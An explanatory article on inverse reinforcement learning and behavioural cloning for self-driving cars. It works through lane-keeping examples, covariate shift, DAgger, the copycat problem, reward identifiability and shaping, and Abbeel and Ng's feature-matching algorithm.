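# Inverse reinforcement learning for driving: how rewards are recovered from drivers and when they apply to new situations

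## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover from a driver?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how desirable it is. In driving, the recordings come from human drivers, and the inferred reward is an estimate of what those drivers were trying to achieve, such as keeping near the middle of the lane without sharp movements of the wheel. A self-driving car can then use that reward to plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

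Researchers are interested in inverse reinforcement learning for driving largely because they hope a driver's aims will carry over to situations missing from the recordings better than the driver's individual movements would. Whether this happens depends partly on what the method recovers from the recordings.

### A car in a lane

Most work on IRL describes driving as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The state includes everything about the present that affects what happens next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in a city, so the model can leave out the engine, tyres and suspension. An action is something the driver can choose to do, such as turning the wheel. Transition probabilities give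 the chance of each possible next state after the driver acts, and they account for wind, a wet road and other people's driving.

A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of each action, including in states the car never reaches. A trajectory is a sequence of states, and usually actions, over time. A demonstration is the recorded trajectory of an expert, here usually a human driver. Demonstrations therefore show the driver's policy only in the states the driver visited.

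In an invented example, a car is 1 m off the lane centre, and a recorder notes its offset at three moments. The driver can stay there, ease back over the two steps between them, or return at once. The state is the offset, the action is the change in offset before the next moment, and the transitions are trivial because the car goes exactly where the driver steers it. Drivers stay 10% of the time, ease back 60% and return at once 30%.

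To compare the trajectories, an analyst needs features, which are measured properties of a state or trajectory that the reward weighs. The example has two features. The first is the sum of squared offsets, which measures how far the car is from the centre and for how long. The second is the sum of squared changes in offset, which represents steering effort. Squaring makes large values count disproportionately, so a car 1 m off centre scores four times as much as a car 0.5 m off.

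| Trajectory | Offsets (m) | How often drivers choose it | Sum of squared offsets | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1, 1, 1 | 10% | 3 | 0 |
| Ease back | 1, 0.5, 0 | 60% | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Return at once | 1, 0, 0 | 30% | 1 | 1 |

For easing back, the squared offsets are 1, 0.25 and 0, for a total of 1.25, and the two half-metre changes each add 0.25 to the steering effort. Averaging each column over the drivers' choices gives 1.35 for squared offset (0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 1) and 0.6 for steering effort. Each of these averages is a feature expectation, which is the average total of a feature over the trajectories that a policy produces.

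### The reward as a set of trade-offs

The simplest reward built from features is a weighted sum, r(s) = θ·f(s). Here f(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this form for highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a feature also depends on the action, as steering effort does, f(s, a) replaces f(s) and the method is otherwise unchanged.

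A weighted sum has a convenient property. The reward for a whole trajectory is the weights times the feature totals, and the expected reward of a policy is the weights times its feature expectations. Nothing else about the policy matters to its score. (Abbeel and Ng also discount the future, multiplying the reward at each later moment by a further factor below one. Over three moments the example can do without.)

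In the lane example both weights are negative, because distance from the centre and steering effort are both undesirable. Engineers often call such a term a cost or a penalty. The ratio of the weights determines how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of the other. If the weight on squared offset is −1 and the weight on steering effort is −2, one unit of steering effort lowers the reward as much as two units of squared offset.

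Changing the relative weights changes the best trajectory. If the weight on steering effort stays at −1 and the weight on squared offset is −0.1, staying a metre off centre scores −0.3, easing back scores −0.625 and returning at once scores −1.1, so staying is best. With an offset weight of −1, the scores are −3, −1.75 and −2, so easing back is best. With an offset weight of −3, they are −9, −4.25 and −4, so returning at once is best. The car needs no separate instructions for how to steer, because the weights determine which trajectory scores highest.

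### The forward problem and the inverse one

Those sums are a miniature of the forward problem, in which the reward is known and the task is to find the policy. With three trajectories one can simply compare scores. On a real road each action changes the states that come after it, and the number of possible trajectories is far too large to list. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard way round this, which is to compute a value V(s) for each state, the best total reward obtainable from there on:

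V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, the sum runs over all possible next states, and β is the discount factor. This is Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. An algorithm can solve it by starting from any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating until the values barely change. The best policy then takes the action that attains the maximum in each state.

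In the inverse problem, the analyst infers an unknown reward from observed driving. The analyst has demonstrations, a list of features and usually a model of the transitions, and looks for feature weights under which the demonstrated driving makes sense. According to Gammelli and colleagues, most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the weights and solving the forward problem, which means finding a policy that does well under the new weights, until the process converges.

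That takes a lot of computation, which accounts for much of the practical difficulty of using IRL on roads. The number of operations in each pass through Bellman's equation grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A grid with 100 points for each of a single car's two position coordinates, heading and speed has 100 million states.

The drivers' inconsistency is another difficulty. The best policy in a Markov decision process generally picks a single action in each state, so a driver who maximised a fixed reward would do the same thing every time. The drivers in the lane example split 10, 60 and 30. Abbeel and Ng allow for this by assuming only that the expert is trying to maximise the reward, perhaps without succeeding. According to Rawat and Rust, economists have preferred to assume that the person sees things the observer has no record of. For example, a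 driver who stays a metre to the left may be giving room to a cyclist missing from the data, which makes a consistent choice look random to the observer. Any method for fitting the weights must account for this variation.

### Why engineers did not want to write the weights themselves

Inverse reinforcement learning is useful here because the weights are hard to choose by hand. Abbeel and Ng write that a driver has to balance keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but neither felt able to assign weights to these aims confidently. A footnote adds that the "true" reward is easy to state in English, as it is perhaps just the driver's personal happiness. It is hard, however, to write happiness as a function of the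 positions and speeds of cars.

In practice, engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. Abbeel and Ng reported this in 2004, based on conversations with people in industry and their own work on robots. They still gave the effort of hand-tuning as a main motivation for the field in their encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues worked at Motional, a self-driving company, on a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's trajectory. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they write that developers typically hand-tune the function a planner uses to score its options, and that improving performance in one area often causes unintended regressions elsewhere.

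The lane example suggests why. If a test car sits a metre off centre, an engineer will raise the penalty on offset, but raising it too far makes the car jerk back into place. With two features and one situation, this is easy to spot and fix. A real planner uses the same weights in every scene, so a penalty that centres the car well on an empty road also affects how far it moves over for a cyclist.

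Abbeel and Ng observe that people teach teenagers to drive by demonstration because it is easier than stating a reward function. They tested this approach on a simulated highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other cars, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lateral position and its distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad, and in every case the algorithm found a policy that reproduced the style.

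Two of the terrible styles show what weights can add to a description of behaviour. In one, the driver kept to the verge on the right and came back onto the road to hit cars in the right lane. In the other, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other traffic, hitting any cars in the way. The car was in collision 6% of the time in both demonstrations, so the collision rate doesn't distinguish them, but the learned weights do. For the driver whose goal was to hit cars, collision has the largest of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng print, and it is positive. For the driver who hit cars only as a side effect of ignoring them, collision has the smallest weight, less than an eightieth of the weight on being in the middle lane.

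This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm recovered the driver's true reward. The experiment had no true reward to compare against, and a person inspected the candidate policies and picked one for each style. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights "generally make intuitive sense" but that their theory guarantees nothing about them, since different weights can explain the same driving. The theory does guarantee that the learned policy will perform about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, provided that this reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

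### Where the idea came from

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace a version of the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked which objective a given controller is optimal for and solved the case with a single control input. In machine learning, the starting point is *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998). According to a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, one motive was scientific, to infer the unseen reward functions of people and animals from their behavior, and another was to help a machine learn a task from someone who can already perform it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then supplied the first algorithms for Markov decision processes. Two of them require the expert's complete policy, and a third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is all that a recording of a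 driver can provide.

Economists had been solving much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. They wanted to estimate preferences as well as summarise behaviour for a reason similar to car makers': to predict what people would do in new situations. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data contain little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would behave under tax rates the country had never tried.

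Ng and Russell's own argument was that a reward describes a task more compactly than a policy does. The field of reinforcement learning presupposes, in wording that Abbeel and Ng repeat, that the reward rather than the policy is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, the reward behind a policy for crossing a city might be a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, while the policy itself has to include a turn for every junction.

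Abbeel and Ng roughly measured the benefit in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells. A policy for this grid has to specify an action for each of the 16,384 cells, while the reward needs only 64 weights, one for each block of cells, and about nine in ten of those were zero. Their method, which learned the reward, approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three simpler methods that learned actions directly, and they attributed this to the compact representation. The test favoured their method because they had built the true reward from exactly the features the algorithm received. They also gave the algorithm the grid's transition probabilities and an exact solver for the forward problem. The 64 weights determine the behaviour only in combination with a model of the world, and for a car that model has to include the other drivers.

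## Why does copying a driver's actions fail in unfamiliar situations?

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to learn from a driver, and it needs neither a reward nor a model of the world. It trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state, and the car then drives with that policy. Most end-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor readings directly into a planned path, still learn by imitating human driving logs (Wang, *DriveZero*, 2026). Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues write in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (2026) that planners trained by imitation work well for regular driving but struggle in new scenarios.

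### Cloning the drivers in the lane

In the lane example, each drive contains two decisions, so 100 drives give 200 pairs of a state and the action the driver took there.

| Offset (m) | Change in offset (m) | Pairs per 100 drives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 60 |
| 1 | −1 | 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 |

The analyst then chooses a form for the policy and a loss, which measures how far the policy's actions are from the recorded ones. Suppose the policy is "change = −k × offset" and the loss is the average squared difference. The k that minimizes this loss is the sum of (offset × driver's correction) divided by the sum of squared offsets, which is 75/125, or 0.6. The trained policy removes 60% of the offset at each step, so a 1 m offset shrinks to 0.4 m and then to 0.16 m.

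No driver ever moved 0.6 m. Squared error produces an average of the drivers' choices, which is harmless here, but at a fork in the road averaging left and right would send the car straight into the middle. A policy that outputs probabilities avoids this. It is usually trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the recorded action. At an offset of 1 m, this loss is lowest when the policy matches the frequencies in the table, staying 18% of the time, moving halfway 55% and returning at once 27%.

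With either loss, training treats each of the 200 pairs separately, and the loss doesn't depend on where the car would end up after a wrong action.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

The classic case in driving is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's 1988 paper, *ALVINN*, describes training it on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the road centre 7 m ahead. The van then followed a 400 m path through woods at half a metre per second. No human driver supplied the curves, but Pomerleau hoped to train the network on one later, and warned that it would need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

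In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a network to copy a person's steering. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and produced one of a range of steering directions, with the driver's current steering as the target. After about five minutes of training, with the person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had never encountered.

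Pomerleau had to alter the recordings used to train his network, because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road and the images therefore never show a van that has drifted to one side. He shifted each image in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 cm, and adjusted the steering target to match. On a long straight stretch, the network would also lose its ability to handle bends and learn to steer straight ahead. The shifted images helped with this too, as did a store of 200 recent scenes that Pomerleau kept varied.

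The adjusted steering targets did not come from the driver. To calculate them, Pomerleau had to assume that the driver was aiming to get back to the middle of the road.

### How a small steering error grows

Suppose a cloned policy has learned from a driver who never strayed more than 30 cm from the lane centre. A shadow on the road makes it steer slightly too far right, leaving the car's heading one degree off. At 20 m/s the car moves about 35 cm sideways every second, so within a second it reaches the edge of what the recordings cover. After three seconds it is a metre out, and the lane markings appear at positions in the camera image that no training image contains. The policy still produces a steering command, but the training data did not determine what it should be. The command may well be "straight ahead", since that was almost always correct in the recordings, and the car then leaves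 the lane.

Covariate shift is a difference between the states in the training data and those a trained policy encounters when it acts. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that both come from the same distribution. A driving policy can violate this assumption because its actions partly determine its later inputs, whereas a handwriting recogniser's output doesn't affect which letter comes next.

Tests on recordings can miss the problem because the recorded car stays on course whatever the policy outputs. They can also favor the worse plan. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) points out that a planned path that changes speed but stays in the lane can be further from the driver's recorded path, on average, than one that swerves off the road. In a closed-loop test, by contrast, the system's own actions determine the states it meets next. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge*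 (2026) uses one because a small planning error can change later observations, interactions and risk.

A theorem by Ross and Bagnell limits how bad the damage can be. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Let T be the number of decisions, and let ε be the policy's average error rate on the states the expert visits. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, then

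J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost, π is the cloned policy and π\* is the expert's. Take a policy that departs from the driver once in a thousand decisions, ε = 0.001, and let it drive for one minute at ten decisions a second, so that T = 600. The extra cost can then reach 0.001 × 600², or 360. The costs are capped, so even a minute of nothing but bad decisions would cost only 600.

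The figure of 360 is an upper bound, reached only if all of the policy's errors fall on the first decision. An average error of 0.001 over 600 decisions would then mean a 60% chance of error on the first decision, and that error would have to ruin all 600. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses its own last output as its next input. With the same ε and T, their formula for that example gives about 126 mistakes, even though the program is right 99.9% of the time when given the correct previous output.

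The bound is much lower if the error rate is ε on the states that the policy itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. With u = 1, the extra cost for the minute of driving is at most 0.6. A small u is reasonable for a drift of a few centimetres, which a driver can correct in a moment, but not for pulling out in front of a lorry. If a single error can spoil the rest of the drive, u grows with T and the bound is no longer much lower.

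### Showing the policy how to recover

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get the lower bound. It first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. The policy then drives, and the expert gives the right action for every state it reaches. The algorithm adds these pairs to the data, trains a new policy on all the data collected so far and repeats the process. The data gradually come to include the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to and the expert's actions for recovering from them.

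Researchers tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a person demonstrating how to steer on a floating track that a badly steered kart would fall off. With plain cloning, extra demonstration laps did not improve performance because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed the person recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

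The comparison of 0.6 with 360 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. DAgger's ε is the error of the best single policy over the states collected in all the rounds, and that mixture is harder to fit than the actions of a driver who stays in the middle of the road. DAgger is also difficult for the driver. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, point out that a person who has to give steering commands without controlling the car responds late and then over-corrects. In their alternative, the driver supervises and takes over only when necessary. The algorithm assumes the car is doing well enough unless the driver takes over. In simulated and real driving tests, their system learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

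Engineers can also create the missing states artificially, as Pomerleau did. In 2018, Waymo presented ChauffeurNet, a driving network trained partly on trajectories in which engineers had moved the car from its recorded position, so that the network learned to return smoothly. With this method, no driver has to label mistakes, but the training covers only the kinds of departure the engineers thought of.

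More recent theory suggests that plain cloning handles long tasks better than the older analysis implied. In that analysis, the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows with T², where T is the length of the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that with the logarithmic loss the number need grow only in proportion to T, and that interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert did not increase with the length of the task.

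This doesn't contradict the εT² bound, which takes the error rate as given, regardless of how much data was needed to achieve it. The result also has conditions that are hard to meet in driving. The expert must always take the same action in the same state, but the drivers in the lane example split three ways. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues show that growth with T² can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. They also assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates the algorithm can choose from. A human driver uses mirrors and memory, so a network that receives one small camera image may be unable to represent what the driver does. Foster and colleagues expect that the instabilities of cloning and the benefits of interaction "likely arise in practice".

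### The copycat problem

Covariate shift concerns states missing from the data. A cloned policy can also fail in situations the data contain, if training gives it an easier way to predict the driver's actions than responding to the road.

Suppose a driver holds a steady speed for 59 seconds, then brakes for one second because the car ahead slows down. At ten decisions per second, a policy that always keeps the car's current speed agrees with the driver in 590 of the 600 decisions. Its loss is low, but it will run into the car ahead. This is the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats the car's recent motion instead of reacting to the scene. Collecting more ordinary driving doesn't help much, because the shortcut works just as well on the new recordings.

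Pomerleau dealt with a small version of this problem in 1988 with ALVINN, a neural network for driving. One input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to indicate the same for the current image. Because the answer rarely changes between images, the network could have just copied the input to the output. To make it work out the answer from the current image, Pomerleau set the input at random early in training and supplied the true value only later.

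KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open training recipe that the research group released in November, also withholds the tempting input until late in training. Its policy receives the current front-camera image and one from a second earlier, the car's speed, and optional target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on the route. The target points offer a shortcut of their own, since a policy can steer towards them even when they lie off the road. Training therefore has three stages:

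1. The network learns to interpret camera images, for example by locating other vehicles, without the speed or the target points.
2. A planner joins the network and learns to drive with the car's speed as an input, but still without target points.
3. The planner receives target points, while the image-processing part stays fixed. The training program deletes each point with a probability of 91%, so about three quarters of the examples have none at all.

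The planner also learns to pick one path when several are possible, as at the fork in the road, whereas training with a squared-error loss would teach it to average them.

KE:SAI trained the policy on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day, on one machine with eight H100 chips. In the AlpaSim simulator, the policy outperformed Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model trained on 80,000 hours of selected driving, and its successor Alpamayo 1.5. However, about seven hours of the policy's training data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes. Using the same weights on six benchmarks, the policy performed about as well as the best published policies trained under the same conditions. This comparison excludes policies that engineers had refined in closed loop or tuned to a particular benchmark, so it doesn't show how pure imitation compares with those methods. KE:SAI also reports that introducing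 target points late worked better than providing them from the start with the same amount of computing.

### How far a cloned policy generalises

A cloned policy can still work when a car leaves the recorded states. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that a policy that has learned the patterns in an expert's behaviour can handle unseen cases with the same structure. In the lane example, no recorded car was ever 2 m off centre, but a policy that removes 60% of the offset at each step brings a car from there to 0.8 m and then to 0.32 m.

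The rule succeeds because its only input is the offset, and the recordings contain enough different offsets to determine its single weight. The kart policy was also linear, but its inputs were the colours of 475 pixels. A linear policy with those inputs can recover from mistakes, since DAgger produced one that did, but the expert's laps didn't vary enough to determine the weights that recovery depends on.

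Copying can also fail when the expert has information that the learner lacks. In simulation, the expert is often a program that uses data the learner's cameras can't provide, so it may brake for a hazard the learner can't see. *LEAD* (2025) describes changes that narrow such gaps in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The resulting imitation policy scored 95 on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive and more than doubled the previous best results on two others.

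High scores of this kind can still depend on familiar objects and scenarios. KE:SAI's *Talks* includes a September 2026 lecture by Andreas Geiger on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired CARLA routes with 30 objects and 70 scenarios new to the tested policies. Several leading policies did much worse on the new versions. They had memorised how to avoid particular obstacles and ignored some of the new ones.

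## Why do many rewards explain the same driving?

Instead of copying a driver, a planner can infer the driver's reward and plan with it, but recorded driving doesn't determine a single reward. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, point out the simplest case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so is consistent with any recording. According to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. The extent to which demonstrations determine the reward is called identifiability, and in driving it depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

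### Rescaled weights and ranges of weights

Doubling both weights in the lane example, or multiplying them by any other positive number, scales every score equally and leaves the trajectories' order unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward at each moment also preserves the order there, because all three trajectories last three moments. If trips vary in length, the constant can change the order, and a large enough bonus per moment would make it best never to arrive. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, notes that if drivers choose with some randomness, doubling the rewards leaves their choice probabilities unchanged only if the random part doubles too.

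Observed driving also determines the ratio between the weights only loosely. Suppose one driver always eases back. If the weight on steering effort is −1 and the weight on squared offset is −w, staying scores −3w, easing back scores −1.25w − 0.5, and returning at once scores −w − 1. Easing back is best for any w between about 0.29 and 2, a sevenfold range, even though the driver is consistent.

The group that split 10, 60 and 30 presents the opposite difficulty. All three trajectories are optimal at once only if both weights are zero.

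### How shaping can hide a preference

A further ambiguity can change what a reward appears to be about. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which an engineer adds hints to a known reward so that a learning algorithm finds good behaviour sooner. They wanted to know which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer starts with a potential, which is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The engineer then adds the following amount to the reward for each move from state s to state s′:

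F(s, s′) = βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here β is the discount factor, as in Bellman's equation. Over a long drive through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions come to

[βΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + β[βΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + β²[βΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The driver does not control the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

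Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can alter the best policy unless we assume more about the decision process. For example, a bonus of 1 for each half-metre move towards the lane centre, with no penalty for moving away, would reward weaving.

The theorem is a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward. Two invented drivers are each a metre off centre, with β = 0.9. After the three moments of the lane example, each car keeps its last offset indefinitely. The first driver dislikes both being off centre and steering, with a weight of −1 on each feature. The second dislikes only steering.

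For the first driver, let Φ be −10 times the squared offset. The original penalty for staying a metre off centre is 1 at each moment, and shaping adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, which cancels it. Shaping also cancels the penalty for staying at any other offset and adds bonuses for moving inwards. For the relaxed driver, let Φ be +10 times the squared offset. Shaping then adds a penalty of 1 for each moment spent a metre off centre, although this driver has no preference for the centre.

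| Trajectory | Centring driver, original total | Centring driver, shaped total | Relaxed driver, original total | Relaxed driver, shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Ease back | −1.7 | 8.3 | −0.475 | −10.475 |
| Return at once | −2 | 8 | −1 | −11 |

Shaping adds 10 to all the centring driver's totals and subtracts 10 from all the relaxed driver's totals. The centring driver still eases back and the relaxed driver still stays put, so we could not tell from recordings of their driving which version of the reward was real.

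Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of the two squared features rules out both shaped rewards, because they depend on the offset multiplied by the change in offset, and the sum can't express that product. A neural network that takes in the full state and action can express it, so using one doesn't rule them out. The simple reward is easier to identify only because the analyst has assumed its form.

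Drivers' inconsistency also helps identify the reward. In a standard model, drivers choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one, so how often they choose a worse action indicates how much worse it is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) states the resulting theorem that, with the transitions, the discount factor and the amount of randomness fixed, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a shaping term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general states and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value where the expert never goes.

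Economists usually choose among the remaining rewards by convention. They fix the reward for one action in each state, often at zero, and Kang shows that this determines all the others. In the lane example, an analyst might assign zero to holding the current offset. For the centring driver, that convention selects the shaped reward in the table, in which being off centre carries no penalty. The convention works for predicting the same driver on the same road, but it can affect predictions once the car or the road behaves differently.

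### Matching the driver's results without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng avoided the need to find the true reward. They relied on feature expectations, which with discounting are

μ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + βf(s₁) + β²f(s₂) + … ]

for a car that follows policy π. Let μ_E be the driver's feature expectations and θ\* the driver's true, unknown weights. If the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε, then

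|θ\*·μ(π) − θ\*·μ_E| = |θ\*·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖θ\*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the difference between the policy's value and the driver's. The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The second uses Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the weight vector has length at most 1. Some limit is needed because multiplying the weights by 100 would multiply the difference in value by 100 without changing anyone's driving.

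The argument holds for every θ\* within the limit, so nobody has to know which one is correct. If the driver's reward also includes something the features miss, Abbeel and Ng show that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest value of the missing part.

A policy can satisfy the guarantee exactly without driving like the demonstrator. In a fourth trajectory for the lane example, the car moves halfway to the centre and stays there. Its offsets are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so its squared offset is 1.5 and its steering effort 0.25. A policy that stays put 6.25% of the time, stops halfway 45% and returns at once 48.75% has the same feature expectations as the drivers, 1.35 for squared offset and 0.6 for steering effort. It therefore earns the same expected reward as they do under any weighted sum of the two features, yet it never eases back to the centre, which they do 60% of the time.

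In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object that many policies can produce the same feature expectations, and that Abbeel and Ng's feature matching gives no principle for choosing among them. The guarantee from feature matching also holds only in the setting of the demonstrations. Feature expectations depend on the road, the traffic and the starting positions, so two policies that match in one setting can differ in another.

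### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

The algorithm finds a matching policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list with its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

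Suppose the starting policy in the original lane example, with three trajectories, is to stay put. Its feature expectations are 3 for squared offset and 0 for steering effort, while the drivers' are 1.35 and 0.6. The weights that give the widest margin are −0.94 on squared offset and +0.34 on steering effort. The second weight is positive because the drivers steer more than a car that never steers, so the reward favors steering for its own sake. The best trajectory under these weights is to return at once.

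When staying and returning are both on the list, weights of −0.45 and −0.89 give the widest margin, and easing back is the best trajectory under those weights. Once easing back is also on the list, no weights put the drivers ahead of all three trajectories, so the algorithm stops.

It returns a list of policies. A person can inspect them and pick one, or a program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each drive. In this example, the mixture that matches the drivers is 10% staying, 60% easing back and 30% returning. It happens to reproduce their driving because no other mixture of the three fits. Neither set of weights explains that mixture. Arbital's essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes such a "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy tried so far, a description that fits the positive weight on steering effort well.

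Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops, and that it needs at most

(2k / (ε(1 − β))²) × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations to perform within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. Their simulated grid had 64 features and β = 0.99, so the total reward could never exceed 100. Coming within 1 of the expert with 95% probability would take about ten million demonstrations by this formula. In the experiment a handful brought the algorithm close to the expert, so the bound is a very cautious one.

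### What the highway weights reveal

In the simulated highway experiment, five of the 15 features recorded which of the three lanes or two verges the car was in. The other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, rounded to whole car lengths, with zero meaning a collision. For each driving style the algorithm ran for 30 rounds. Abbeel and Ng printed six of the weights behind each policy they selected:

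| Style | Collision | Left verge | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane, nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
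| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first, then preferred lanes further to the right, and ranked the verges last. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. In the nice version of right-lane driving, the driver used the verge to get around other cars. The signs of the collision weights match these descriptions.

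The learned policies matched the demonstrations more closely in some driving styles than in others. In the nice right-lane style, the demonstrator spent 71% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy spent 74%. In the nasty style, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, but the learned policy spent only 32%. It was also in collision slightly more often than the demonstrator.

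The last row of the table shows why readers should interpret individual weights with caution. This driver never left the middle lane, so the recording contains no evidence about which of the other lanes was worse. Yet the learned penalty on the right lane is almost twice the penalty on the left. That difference reflects the policies the algorithm had already tried, because the weights point from those policies' feature expectations towards the driver's.

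The five weights on lateral position also sum to zero in every row, apart from rounding. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so adding the same number to all five weights would change every policy's reward by the same amount. The driving therefore can't determine that number, and the method's arithmetic happens to make the sum zero.

### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues proposed choosing the reward with the smallest weights that make the demonstrated trajectory outscore every alternative by a margin. The margin grows with how much the alternative differs from the demonstration. For route planning, a natural measure of difference is the number of places on the alternative path that the demonstrator didn't visit. The margin requirement rules out a reward of zero, which scores all trajectories equally, and choosing the smallest weights fixes the reward's scale.

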